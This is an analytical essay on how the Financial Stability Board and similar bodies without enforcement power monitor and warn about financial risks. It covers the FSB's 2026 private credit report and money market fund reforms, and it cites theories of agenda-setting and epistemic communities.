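# Early-warning monitoring by international bodies without enforcement power, and what it implies for advanced AI

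## How a body that cannot compel anyone can still influence policy

Several international bodies watch for dangers that cross borders, publish what they find and recommend how governments should respond. One is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of major economies created in 2009 to monitor threats to the world's financial system. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Health Organization do comparable work in their own fields. None of them can order a government to act on a warning. Their record bears on whether a similar body could help governments anticipate risks from advanced AI.

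In 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, published a list of jurisdictions it considered tax havens. It could not fine them or rewrite their laws. By 2009 the list was empty, because every jurisdiction on it had promised to adopt the OECD's transparency standards. Ferran and Alexander (2011), in *Can Soft Law Bodies be Effective?*, treat the episode as evidence that "naming and shaming" can work, though they also note that practice lagged well behind the promises. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much the list contributed. The OECD was also warning about conduct already under way, which is simpler than forecasting a crisis.

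Enforcement power is the legal ability to compel a government or firm to act, or to punish it for not acting. Bodies without it rely on soft law, meaning agreed standards and recommendations that are not legally binding. International financial regulation consists mainly of soft law. Ferran and Alexander point out that "soft" refers only to its legal status, so the rules themselves can be precise. For example, Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks should hold, is quite detailed.

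An early warning is a signal of possible harm given while there is still time to reduce it. It may concern a vulnerability, which is a weakness that builds up over time and can amplify a shock, or the shock itself, which is an event that acts on the vulnerability and triggers harm. For example, a bank that funds thirty-year mortgages with money it must repay tomorrow has a vulnerability, and a rumour that makes its lenders withdraw their money is a shock. Nobody can predict when such a rumour will start, so financial watchdogs mostly look for vulnerabilities.

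A monitoring body can raise a false alarm, warning of harm that doesn't follow, or miss a harm by giving no warning. It can reduce its misses by warning more readily, but false alarms then rise and people stop listening. Counting either error is hard, because a warning that led someone to avert the harm looks like a false alarm from outside. Counting is hardest for tail risks, unlikely events that would do very great damage, because decades may pass without one. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, cites the philosopher Jon Elster's view that decision-makers can usually list what might happen but cannot put probabilities on it.

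### From detection to reduced harm

A warning reduces harm only if seven steps all succeed. Someone has to detect a danger, diagnose it, communicate it, get it onto the agenda of people with power and recommend a remedy. National authorities then have to implement the remedy, and the remedy has to work. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all seven would succeed about one time in five. In practice the steps are not independent (a respected diagnosis is easier to communicate), but the calculation helps explain how a body can do most of its work well and still prevent little harm.

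Detection fails when the data do not exist or when nobody has the job of watching the place where the danger grows, but diagnosis can fail even when the data are available. Ferran and Alexander write that before 2008 some regulators judged financial firms individually and let them experiment with risk management as long as each firm's results looked satisfactory. That approach ignored the firms' combined borrowing across the system. Haas offers a psychological reason for such mistakes: people fit new situations into frameworks they already have and often overlook whatever does not fit.

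Communication fails when a warning is so hedged that it commits its author to nothing, or when it goes in confidence to people who cannot act on it. A body that needs its members' consent to publish also has a continuing reason to soften the text, since it may be criticising those same members.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems decision-makers take up, rather than what they do about them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* lists limited bandwidth, competing demands and political disagreements among the obstacles. Good data does not remove these obstacles. *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, a comparison of seven countries, assumes that an indicator attracts no attention until political actors take it up. Those actors may use it for their own purposes, and Haas observes that statistics can be used to justify waiting until somebody else will bear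 the blame.

Some international standards are too vague to apply until national authorities write more detailed rules. Others arrive late, even though informal bodies have a reputation for speed. Ferran and Alexander write that European politicians wanted quick accounting changes during the 2007–9 crisis, but the European Commission found the responsible standard-setting body (an international committee that writes common rules for one sector) "inflexible, slow, over-academic and out of touch".

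An international body without enforcement power depends on national authorities to implement its recommendations. In *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board*, written as the G20 was setting up the FSB, Arner and Taylor stress that final responsibility for sound financial systems stays with each country's own authorities. Domestic politics can therefore affect implementation. *Compliance forces, domestic policy process, and international regulatory standards* (2019) traces how outside pressure to adopt the Basel bank rules played out within Turkey's own institutions. Even after a country adopts a rule, the harm may continue because supervisors do not apply it, business moves beyond its reach, or the original diagnosis was wrong.

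### What "monitoring" can mean

People use the word "monitoring" for quite different jobs. In risk monitoring, a body looks for what could go wrong. In compliance monitoring, also called implementation monitoring, it checks whether members have put agreed recommendations into national rules, often through peer review, in which the other members examine one member's policies. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals depend on a related kind of checking. *Revisiting the assumptions of the data revolution as an accelerator* describes how the goals, which are not legally binding, rely instead on measurable targets and 231 standard indicators. In scientific assessment, a body reports what researchers know about a subject and how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, sets out policy options in its reports without telling governments which to choose.

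These jobs are easy to confuse because one organisation often does more than one of them. The FSB's mandate, for example, includes assessing vulnerabilities and monitoring how well countries meet standards. But a country can pass every compliance review while a danger that no standard covers builds up, and a first-rate scientific assessment may contain no warning. Compliance is also the easiest of the three to measure, so people may be tempted to treat a high score as a sign of safety.

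### Explanations of influence without authority

The most widely used account of how issues win attention comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on health and transport policy in the United States. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes problems, policies and politics as three separate streams. Attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, while specialists work slowly on solutions that may not yet have support. The politics stream carries changes of government, pressure from interest groups and what policymakers take to be the national mood. Policy changes markedly only when the three streams meet, during a brief window of opportunity. Joining them usually requires a "policy entrepreneur", someone who waits for such a window and invests time and reputation in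 attaching a favoured solution to the problem then getting attention.

In this account, a warning body can supply figures to the problem stream and proposals to the policy stream, but it cannot create the political opportunity to act on them. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis give a domestic example in *From policy theory to application*. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number, yet it took up the problem only about six months before the next election, when missing the target threatened its survival. If Kingdon is right, a warning body has its best chance of influencing policy just after a crisis, with a worked-out proposal ready.

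Almost any success can be explained this way afterwards. Herweg and colleagues try to make the idea testable by predicting that agenda change is more likely when a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes. They want researchers to study windows that opened and led to nothing. Repeated failures of this kind, despite a feasible proposal and a willing sponsor, would count against Kingdon, as would repeated warnings that moved governments in quiet times. Most scholars have not run such tests. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 set out to apply it. Howlett (2016) also warns against applying the framework directly to what happens after agenda-setting.

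Haas gives experts a larger role. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a common policy project. After a shock, leaders may not know what their own interests are, so they turn to specialists, who interpret the situation and narrow the options that look viable. If the specialists then gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes routine and outlasts the crisis. Protection of the ozone layer is one of his cases. *Understanding the epistemic sources of regulatory convergence* (2026), a conference paper on German financial policy, extends a similar idea, arguing that research-driven central banks can push countries' rules closer together without intending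 to.

Haas set a demanding test, in which researchers compare countries where the expert community was active with countries where it was not, and look at policy before, during and after that activity. If policy changed in similar ways in both groups, the experts probably did not matter much. Two decades later Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research examined single cases, which cannot supply that comparison, and concentrated on scientists.

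*Between power and purpose* (Kapstein, 1992), in the same journal issue, suggests that expertise alone does not explain how central bankers came to agree on a single international standard for bank capital. They all understood that a run on one international bank could become a global catastrophe, but at first they disagreed on what to do. Kapstein credits the eventual agreement to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. Haas himself accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. A warning body's diagnosis may therefore influence policy only as far as a powerful member wants it to.

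Legal scholars point out that governments copy non-binding international standards into domestic law, and that the IMF and the World Bank use them as benchmarks when they assess countries. Investors may lend at lower rates to states and banks that comply, and some banks adopt a standard before their own governments do, to look trustworthy. Ferran and Alexander think these pressures can leave a state with little choice, but they expect them to have the least effect on powerful countries that are unlikely to need international loans. Arner and Taylor see a different limit. They expected a stronger Financial Stability Board to raise supervisory standards around the world, but doubted that it could settle who pays when a cross-border bank fails, which they thought would require binding law. Together, these arguments suggest that soft law can work when everyone gains from a common rule, but fails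 when somebody has to accept a loss.

The soft-law account would be weaker if many countries signed up to standards without changing what they do, and the tax-haven list comes close to being such a case. It would also be weaker if countries that ignore the standards could borrow as cheaply as those that follow them. The international lawyer Jan Klabbers, whom Ferran and Alexander quote, objects instead that soft law works too well. He fears that it lets the powerful escape the formal procedures that protect everybody else.

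Concern for reputation can also influence policy, even when no institution is applying pressure. In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted, the country's central bank governor promised to move quickly to the latest international banking standards. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, explains the promise as an attempt to reassure foreign companies that saw Iran's banks as a critical weakness. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* finds more broadly that ties among banks, regulators and investors lead regulators outside the main financial centres to respond to what regulators elsewhere have already done. Peer review relies on the same motive, since the officials who examine one another's policies will have to keep working together. Evidence that regulators with few foreign ties adopted standards just as fast would count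 against this account. A drawback of relying on reputation is that a government trying to impress outsiders may choose the rules they notice over the ones its own banks need.

All of these accounts could be true of a single episode, but they predict that different governments will move first after a warning. In Kingdon's model, the first to move would be governments facing a crisis or an election at home. In Haas's, they would be those whose ministries already employ the experts. If soft law and reputation drive the response, they would be countries that depend on foreign lenders. Kapstein's evidence suggests that the response depends on what Washington and London want.

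Most of the record examined below concerns the FSB because it has a wide mandate to look for vulnerabilities but no legal power over anyone. The BIS warned about credit before the 2008 crisis, while the IMF largely failed to see the crisis coming, so comparing the two helps separate failures of persuasion from failures of detection. Pandemic and famine warning systems show whether warnings fail at the same points outside finance, in fields where people die when the response is late.

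## How the Financial Stability Board looks for emerging risks

The FSB grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Forum in 1999 on the recommendations of Hans Tietmeyer, then head of Germany's central bank (FSB, 2018). One of the Forum's first jobs was to collect the existing international standards on financial regulation and choose twelve for the whole world to adopt. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) points out that the countries that were supposed to improve their practices had no seat at the Forum. Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, had argued in the summer of 1999 that it was unreasonable to expect governments to follow rules made without them. New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*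 (2013) quotes Martin in support of opening the FSB to still more countries.

After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders agreed in April 2009 to relaunch the Forum as the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September (The Global Treasurer, *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability*, 2009). Its members now include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB). The IMF, the World Bank, the BIS, the OECD and standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee are also members. About 70 other jurisdictions take part only through regional consultative groups.

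The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), a revision of the 2009 text, commits member jurisdictions to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews. Its penultimate article states that the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so a member that breaks these commitments may face criticism from other members, but no penalty.

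The FSB has no enforcement power, but many of its members do. The United States is represented by its Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Britain by its Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The charter requires their representatives to be central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies, deputy finance ministers or officials of similar rank. The current chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. The OECD's list of tax havens put pressure on outsiders, whereas the FSB mostly warns its own members, who have helped to write the warnings and can choose to act on them at home.

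### From members' data to a published warning

The FSB supervises no banks or funds, so it depends on others for most of its information. According to its *Vulnerabilities Assessment* page, national authorities contribute what they see in their own markets, and the IMF, BIS, OECD and World Bank add their own monitoring. Securities regulators contribute through their international association, IOSCO. A technical sub-committee, the Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities, discusses new and changing risks.

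The Analytical Group supports the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, whose members normally also sit in the FSB's governing Plenary. This committee debates how much each risk matters. It concentrates on problems that could spread from one country's financial system to another's, because national authorities find these hard to see. It also runs an exercise with the IMF on less likely but more disruptive scenarios.

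The committee reports to the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, and can propose action. The Plenary decides by consensus. An analyst's concern must therefore get through at least two rounds of discussion among senior officials before the FSB adopts it as its own view, and in either round an official can ask for more evidence or milder wording.

After each in-person Plenary, the FSB publishes a press release summarising the vulnerabilities members discussed. The chair also writes to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they meet. These letters matter because they reach the ministers, who can ask a parliament for new laws, while finance ministries send only deputies to the Plenary. In Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, sent before a meeting on 31 August, the chair warned of a market correction that could be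 disorderly and spread across borders.

If a problem needs new rules, the vulnerabilities committee refers it to another FSB committee or to the responsible standard-setting body. For example, a bank capital problem would go to the Basel Committee, and an investment fund problem to IOSCO. The charter lets the FSB write a standard itself when the subject falls outside every other body's area or cuts across several. It did so in 2011 for winding up failing financial firms. Standard-setting bodies report to the FSB on their work but keep their independence, so the FSB can't order them to work faster.

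### The 2021 surveillance framework

In September 2021 the FSB tried to make this process more systematic with a surveillance framework developed by a group under John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The framework has four principles (FSB, 2021). The FSB should focus on vulnerabilities that could have global consequences. It should scan for them systematically and look ahead, while staying flexible. It should recognise differences among countries. It should also use its own advantages without duplicating other institutions' work.

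Systematic scanning is probably the most useful of these for finding new risks. Officials who only tell one another what worries them may spend the meeting on last year's problems. The framework's taxonomy, an agreed classification of vulnerabilities, gives the committee a reason to ask about areas nobody has brought up.

The framework also provides common definitions of vulnerability, shock and resilience. Resilience is the system's capacity to absorb a shock. The FSB focuses more on vulnerabilities that remain material after accounting for resilience, which it calls "net vulnerabilities". Suppose two countries' banks have made equally risky property loans, but one country's banks hold twice as much capital to absorb losses. Both countries have the same gross vulnerability, but the one with more bank capital has a smaller net vulnerability. Focusing on net vulnerabilities helps officials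 avoid raising an alarm about every large gross vulnerability, but it also means that officials who overestimate resilience may dismiss a danger that the data correctly showed.

The framework sorts global vulnerabilities into those that are material now, those that may become material within two to three years, and those that may do so later. The later categories let officials record a concern before they can show that it is urgent. The FSB monitors and analyses the vulnerabilities it judges material more intensively, and discusses policy where that seems appropriate.

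The FSB's short public statements include little of this sorting. After the June 2026 Plenary in London, the FSB (2026) listed high asset prices, government debt, leveraged trading in government bonds, private credit and possible operational outages, then added the conflict in the Middle East and cyber risks from powerful AI models. It did not rank these concerns, attach probabilities or assign them to the framework's time horizons. If a crisis begins in any of these areas, the FSB will be able to point to a warning, but an outsider would struggle to use the list to count its misses and false alarms.

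### Working papers, reports and recommendations

In central banking, a working paper normally presents its authors' own research and does not commit their institution to the conclusions. The FSB draws on such papers, but its charter does not mention them. An FSB monitoring report has more authority because the Plenary's role includes adopting reports. It contains what members are prepared to say jointly about a market, but does not commit them to a remedy.

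Unlike a report that only describes a risk, a policy recommendation sets out what members should do and is followed up. The charter calls for public consultation on policy proposals, and members promise to take part in monitoring of how they implement agreed recommendations. For example, under the recommendations on borrowing by non-bank financial firms that the FSB finalised in July 2025, each authority should have a framework for finding and monitoring the risks at home. In November 2026 the Plenary discussed how implementation was going, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news article on the meeting.

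### The private credit report of May 2026

Private credit is lending by funds and other non-banks directly to companies, on privately negotiated terms. Typically, an asset manager raises money from pension funds and insurers and lends it to a medium-sized company, often one owned by a private equity firm. The loan usually has no public credit rating, and it is rarely traded, so outsiders have no market price to watch.

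Other institutions worried about private credit before the FSB did. The footnotes to its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) cite an IMF chapter on the market's risks from April 2024, an ECB article from May 2024 and a Bank of England report from November 2024. In November 2025 the FSB's Plenary met in Riyadh and made private credit one of its priorities for 2026, as Jones (2025) reported for Reuters. In its work programme, which A&O Shearman's *FSB 2026 work programme* (2026) summarises, the FSB then promised to complete a report.

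The working group had members from Canada, the euro area, Hong Kong, South Africa, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, along with the IMF, the BIS, the Basel Committee and IOSCO. It sent authorities a survey and a data template, which Japan also answered, and consulted market participants and academics. The FSB published the result on 6 May 2026.

The group first chose a narrow definition, direct non-bank lending to medium-sized companies, and estimated the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. About $1 trillion of that was in the United States, where the market had tripled since 2019. The FSB attributes the growth partly to changes in bank regulation that many of its members helped to design after the 2008 crisis.

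Much of the report concerns banks, because they could spread losses from private credit to the rest of the financial system. Authorities in five jurisdictions, which cover most of the world's private credit funds, could identify about $220 billion in bank credit lines to the funds, including undrawn amounts. Estimates from commercial data ranged from $270 billion to $500 billion. One private-sector analysis, using a slightly broader definition, found about $455 billion at the largest US banks alone. The global figure from official sources may therefore be less than half the true one. Even the higher estimates are a small share of banks' total assets, so this vulnerability looks less alarming once you allow for the banks' resilience.

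Banks are also exposed in other ways. One study the FSB cites found that about half the companies that borrow from private credit funds also borrow from banks. If one of these companies fails, both lenders could lose money. Banks also pay private credit funds to take on part of the risk of the banks' loans. If a bank has lent money to the fund that is protecting it, some of the risk may come back to the bank just when it needs the protection.

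The evidence on borrowers is more worrying, although it comes largely from rating agencies and covers only part of the market. Borrowers typically owed five to six times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with about four times in the comparable leveraged loan market. Without some optimistic adjustments to earnings, the figure could be nearer seven. The outright default rate was about 1%, or around 5% including cases where lenders eased the terms to keep a borrower from failing. About 12% of loans let borrowers add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Lending was also concentrated in a few industries, including technology, and AI-related companies accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025.

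Private credit funds have traditionally locked up investors' money for years, which protects them from runs. More of them now let investors withdraw periodically, and individual investors' share of US private credit assets rose from almost nothing to about 13% in a decade. Managers often revalue the loans only once a quarter, so an investor who suspects a valuation is out of date has a reason to leave before others do. Early in 2026, several funds received withdrawal requests above their limits, often 5% of the fund per quarter, and some managers enforced the limits. The FSB observes that this may have encouraged further requests.

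### The data nobody had

The FSB is unusually specific about the gaps in its data. A chart in the report shows which figures on bank lending to private credit funds were available for six jurisdictions. Canada could not separate these loans from lending to private equity funds. British officials classified exposures by hand, which probably produced an underestimate. The euro area figures came from a sample of twelve banks. US authorities had figures by type of loan, but legal or other restrictions prevented them from sharing the breakdown with the FSB.

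European fund managers report to regulators, but the forms have no category for private credit funds, so managers usually file them under "other". Managers list only a fund's five largest holdings individually, and many of the loans lack standard identification numbers, so officials cannot easily add up what one company owes to several lenders. The ECB did not have access to these reports and used a commercial database instead. South African authorities relied on outside databases but typically had no subscription to the commercial ones.

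These gaps matter more than ordinary imprecision because private credit's main danger may lie in the connections between institutions. The US car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor went bankrupt in September 2025, and some links among their creditors became fully apparent only afterwards. The companies that failed around that time had creditors in 11 jurisdictions. Markets absorbed the losses without much trouble. A regulator trying to trace those links beforehand would have needed the information the FSB found missing.

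The working group proposed 23 core measures for authorities to track, including funds' debts, bank lending, withdrawals and default rates. It left the measures' calculation methods, warning thresholds and order of priority for later.

### What it concluded and who took it up

The FSB said that no member had reported system-wide stress, but it cautioned that private credit had never been through a long downturn at its present size and that a severe one could expose several weaknesses at once. In its press release, the FSB (2026) encouraged authorities to close data gaps, study links with private equity firms and insurers, and share their approaches to supervision. PwC's *FSB turns spotlight on private credit interconnections* (2026) notes that the report proposes no new rules. The FSB itself promised mainly to continue its analysis and consider other steps, although it had already begun mapping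 the market.

The follow-up on private credit within the FSB and the G20 is easy to trace. The June Plenary named it among the main vulnerabilities, and Bailey raised it in the August letter to the G20. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the October letter mentioned it again. In November the Plenary discussed how private credit and some kinds of reinsurance could make insurers a source of instability. It also considered medium-term work on non-bank finance more generally, covering risk analysis, data gaps, implementation and information-sharing among supervisors.

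Evidence of influence on national authorities is harder to interpret. PwC sees a close match with the Bank of England's system-wide stress exercise for private markets and with the Financial Conduct Authority's plans, but says British regulators were already paying attention to both areas. Standard-setting bodies had also started work before the report appeared. The Basel Committee had published on banks' risk-transfer deals in February 2026, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors was already refining its definition of private credit and its data requests. The idea of a handover is therefore a little misleading, because the same institutions help write the FSB's diagnosis and work on the response, often at the same time. Similar policies do not prove that the FSB caused them. Seven months is also a short time to redesign regulators' reporting forms.

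### Consensus as a source of access and of delay

The main practical argument for the FSB's design is that its members have information outsiders lack. Williams, who chaired the group behind the 2021 framework, said it drew on "the collective views of the FSB's broad membership". The FSB's work on private credit gives this argument some support. A think tank could have bought the commercial data, but it could hardly have asked supervisors in several countries to collect new figures from their banks. However, membership does not give officials a legal right to one another's data, and the restricted US data show the limits of their access. The same difficulty affects the FSB's work on hedge funds. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, reports that data-sharing rules are hampering efforts to address threats in government bond markets.

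Consensus should also give officials a sense of ownership over the diagnosis. Having approved it, they will find it harder to dismiss later as foreign meddling, and they already know the reasoning behind it. They may even accept some embarrassment, as the chart of missing data suggests. A better-written warning from an institution that no finance ministry feels obliged to answer would lack these advantages.

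The drawback may be delay. The FSB published its report about two years after the IMF chapter, eight months after First Brands and Tricolor failed, and some weeks after funds began restricting withdrawals. The report may still prove early for a wider crisis, since none had occurred. But anyone who had followed the IMF, the ECB or the Bank of England would probably have known of the danger already.

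The delay may have had causes other than the need for consensus. Authorities had to agree on a definition and collect figures, some for the first time, which would have taken time even under a director with complete authority. The FSB can also raise a concern before finishing a report. Around the end of 2025, it published a statement on its *Press* page with a headline that included the words "warrant close monitoring, says FSB Chair", referring to private credit and stablecoins.

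The report's wording shows some signs of having been softened. It repeatedly refers to "potential vulnerabilities", although a vulnerability is itself only a potential source of harm. It describes default rates as "low" but rising on broader measures. According to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026), the FSB's secretary general, John Schindler, called them "still moderate" on the day of publication and said the picture became "more concerning" on broader measures. People usually speak more bluntly than committees write, so I wouldn't infer much from a difference of one adjective.

 

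Politics could also have softened the report. The United States has the largest private credit market, and in 2026 it held the G20 chair under a government that, as Jones noted, was keen to ease financial regulation. Under a consensus rule, its officials could have resisted any call for new restrictions. The report proposed no rules, which fits that explanation but equally fits a first study of a market that nobody could measure properly. The drafts would help show which explanation is right, especially if recommendations were removed after members commented.

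Helleiner (2010) anticipated much of this soon after the FSB began work. He listed encouraging compliance, building consensus on the content of standards and winning legitimacy among non-members as very difficult tasks, and suggested that a less ambitious role might support financial stability just as well. The last two tasks conflict. Admitting more countries, as New Rules for Global Finance wants, would answer Martin's old complaint about rules made without the people who must follow them, but it would also increase the number of governments that have to agree before the Plenary can adopt a warning.

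## Non-bank finance: from FSB monitoring to national rules

The FSB's private credit report is too recent to show much about what governments do after a warning, but the FSB's wider work on non-bank finance, meaning lending and investment by institutions other than banks, goes back to 2011. At their Cannes summit that year, G20 leaders agreed to develop policies for the part of the financial system that provides credit outside bank regulation. The 2008 crisis had exposed weaknesses there. Firms had financed long-term loans with funding that investors could withdraw at short notice, and many had borrowed more than outsiders realised. Securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors, had given lenders less reason to care whether borrowers could repay.

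The FSB responded with an annual monitoring exercise and recommendations for particular activities. The account below of what happened to those recommendations relies mostly on the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report by a group led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair.

### What the annual exercise measures

The latest report, the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90% of the world's economic output. The FSB starts with a broad measure of non-bank assets, including those of pension funds, insurers, investment funds and finance companies, which totalled $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024. A year earlier, non-banks held 49.1% of the world's financial assets. Their share has grown partly because stricter capital rules made some lending more expensive for banks.

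The broad total is a poor measure of danger because it includes institutions that are unlikely to suffer a run, such as a pension fund whose members cannot take their money out until they retire. The FSB therefore narrows the total to activities more likely to create vulnerabilities. National authorities classify institutions by what they do rather than their legal names. They look for institutions such as funds that investors might rush to leave, lenders that depend on short-term funding, and vehicles that turn loans into securities. They leave out institutions with no such activities and those that supervisors already cover as part of a banking group.

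The FSB calculates measures of vulnerability for the remaining institutions. One is leverage, which is how much an institution borrows relative to its own money. Another is liquidity transformation, which is high when investors can withdraw quickly but the assets take time to sell. In the 2025 edition, bond funds and mixed funds had high liquidity transformation, while finance companies, broker-dealers and structured finance vehicles had high leverage.

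The narrowing makes the figures more useful, but it depends on authorities knowing what each institution does, which is difficult in areas such as private credit. The exercise is also slow, and the fifteenth edition, which the FSB published in December 2025, has figures only up to the end of 2024. That may be good enough for a weakness that grows over a decade, but not for one that grows in months. G20 leaders were worried about reliance on short-term funding from other financial firms in 2011, but the FSB first collected its more detailed data on some non-banks' use of such funding in the 2025 edition.

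### How a run on a money market fund works

Money market funds were the FSB's clearest early case for action. Companies and households use them much like bank accounts, and the funds lend the money for short periods to banks, companies and governments. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, based in the US, lost money on debt from the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers and could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds until the US government guaranteed the funds.

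Suppose 100 investors each put $1 million into a fund. The fund keeps $40 million in cash, lends $60 million to companies for a few months, and promises to buy back any share for $1 on any day. Then markets come under stress, and the fund could sell its loans immediately for only 95% of their face value. Its assets are now worth $97 million. If the investors shared the loss equally, each would lose 3 cents on the dollar.

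But the fund still pays a full dollar to anyone who leaves. The first 40 investors to leave take all the cash. To pay the next ten, the fund has to sell about $10.5 million of debt at the reduced price. The 50 investors who stayed now own debt worth $47 million, or 94 cents for each dollar they put in. They have lost twice as much as they would have if everyone had shared the loss equally.

An investor therefore has a reason to leave as soon as others seem likely to, even if every company eventually repays its debt. The fund's sales may push prices down further, which hurts other funds that own the same debt. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Money Market Fund Reforms* (2024) identifies sudden withdrawals and hard-to-sell assets as the funds' two main vulnerabilities and notes that each can make the other worse.

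### Widely adopted rules and a second run

In October 2012 IOSCO, the securities regulators' association, issued recommendations on how the funds should value their assets and manage their liquidity, and what safeguards they need if they promise a stable share price. Valuation matters because, by the arithmetic above, investors would have gained little by leaving first if the fund had paid them 97 cents instead of a dollar, at least while it could tell what the debt it held was worth.

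Governments did much of what IOSCO asked. By September 2024 all FSB members had adopted the recommended approach to valuation, and all but five had liquidity rules in force. Those five had a very small share of the market. Of the 12 members that allow funds to promise a stable price, 11 had put the safeguards in place.

Yet in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors again rushed to withdraw from money market funds, and central banks had to intervene. Later that year, IOSCO reviewed the rules in nine jurisdictions that held about 95% of the world's money market fund assets and found them generally in line with its recommendations. The warning had led to national rules, one of the seven steps from detection to reduced harm, but the remedy was inadequate.

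Part of the remedy may even have encouraged investors to run. Under American rules from 2014, some funds could charge withdrawal fees or suspend withdrawals if the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total. This was meant to slow a run, but an investor who sees a fund approaching the threshold has a reason to withdraw before the fund reaches it. The FSB calls this problem a "cliff effect". In the example above, the fund has enough cash for 40 withdrawals, but the fifteenth would leave it with $25 million of cash out of $85 million in total assets, counting the debt at face value. That is just under 30%, so a threshold like this would give investors a reason to withdraw long before the cash ran out.

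The first reforms may have helped despite the run. The pandemic was an exceptional shock, and the withdrawals might have been worse under the old rules. But Quarles, in his foreword to the interim report, suggests judging progress by how often authorities have to step in with extraordinary support, and by that measure the reforms did badly in their first big test.

In October 2021 the FSB (2021) proposed a new set of options from which each country could choose. A country could make departing investors pay the costs they impose on the rest, require a cushion to absorb losses, remove thresholds that cause cliff effects, or make funds hold assets that are easier to sell. The FSB promised that by the end of 2023 it would take stock of what members had adopted, and that by 2026 it would assess whether the measures worked.

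The stocktake, published in February 2024, found uneven progress. Seven jurisdictions had introduced new tools or recalibrated existing ones: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. The European Union, South Africa and Britain were still working on their reforms. The count of seven is not very informative by itself, because it gives Indonesia the same weight as the United States, which has the world's largest money market fund industry, and treats an adjustment to an old tool the same as a major reform. The FSB stated that the review did not examine whether the new measures were effective.

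The remaining work can take years, as it has in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority had already consulted on stronger rules, but in 2026 it was still waiting for the government to replace the existing legislation. On 15 May, more than four and a half years after the FSB's proposals and more than six years after the run, the government said it expected to put forward new legislation.

In early December 2026, the FSB's list of *Reports to the G20* included the year's other reports to the group but not the assessment due that year. The FSB does not put everything it publishes on that list, and the year had a few weeks left. But there was still no official verdict on whether the second set of reforms would prevent another run.

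### Open-ended funds: new rules, similar funds

An open-ended fund lets investors take their money out on demand, often daily. If it owns shares in large companies, it can usually sell them in time. Corporate bonds may take longer to sell, especially in a crisis, so a bond fund can face a version of the run described above. Most of these funds don't promise a fixed price, but the price they pay investors who leave may not reflect the full cost of selling assets in a hurry, in which case the investors who stay bear the rest.

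The FSB made recommendations about this mismatch in 2017, and IOSCO turned them into more detailed guidance the following year. The FSB and IOSCO had earlier considered identifying individual investment firms whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, as the FSB already did for banks. They consulted on a method in 2014 and 2015 but never took it further.

When the two bodies checked progress in 2022, adoption of the rules was high. IOSCO examined 14 jurisdictions with over 92% of the relevant assets. Seven were fully consistent with all ten recommendations it assessed, and 12 with at least six. However, the interim report by Quarles's group for the FSB notes that the design of the funds had not changed much. Investors could still withdraw their money quickly, while the funds' assets remained slow to sell.

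Competition could help explain this. A manager who made investors wait three months for their money might lose those investors to a rival offering daily withdrawals, so few managers would want to move first. General guidance on good liquidity management does not solve that problem. The FSB's revised recommendations of December 2023 concentrated on funds that invest mostly in bonds, and IOSCO published guidance on charging departing investors for the trading costs they cause. The two bodies plan to review national measures by the end of 2026 and to judge their effectiveness by the end of 2028, 11 years after the first recommendations.

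### Securities financing: the missing data

The FSB has had less success in getting data on securities financing, which includes borrowing money against securities. In a repo, a common form of this borrowing, a hedge fund sells a government bond and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. In effect, the bond is collateral for a loan. The lender provides a little less than the bond is worth, and the difference is called the haircut.

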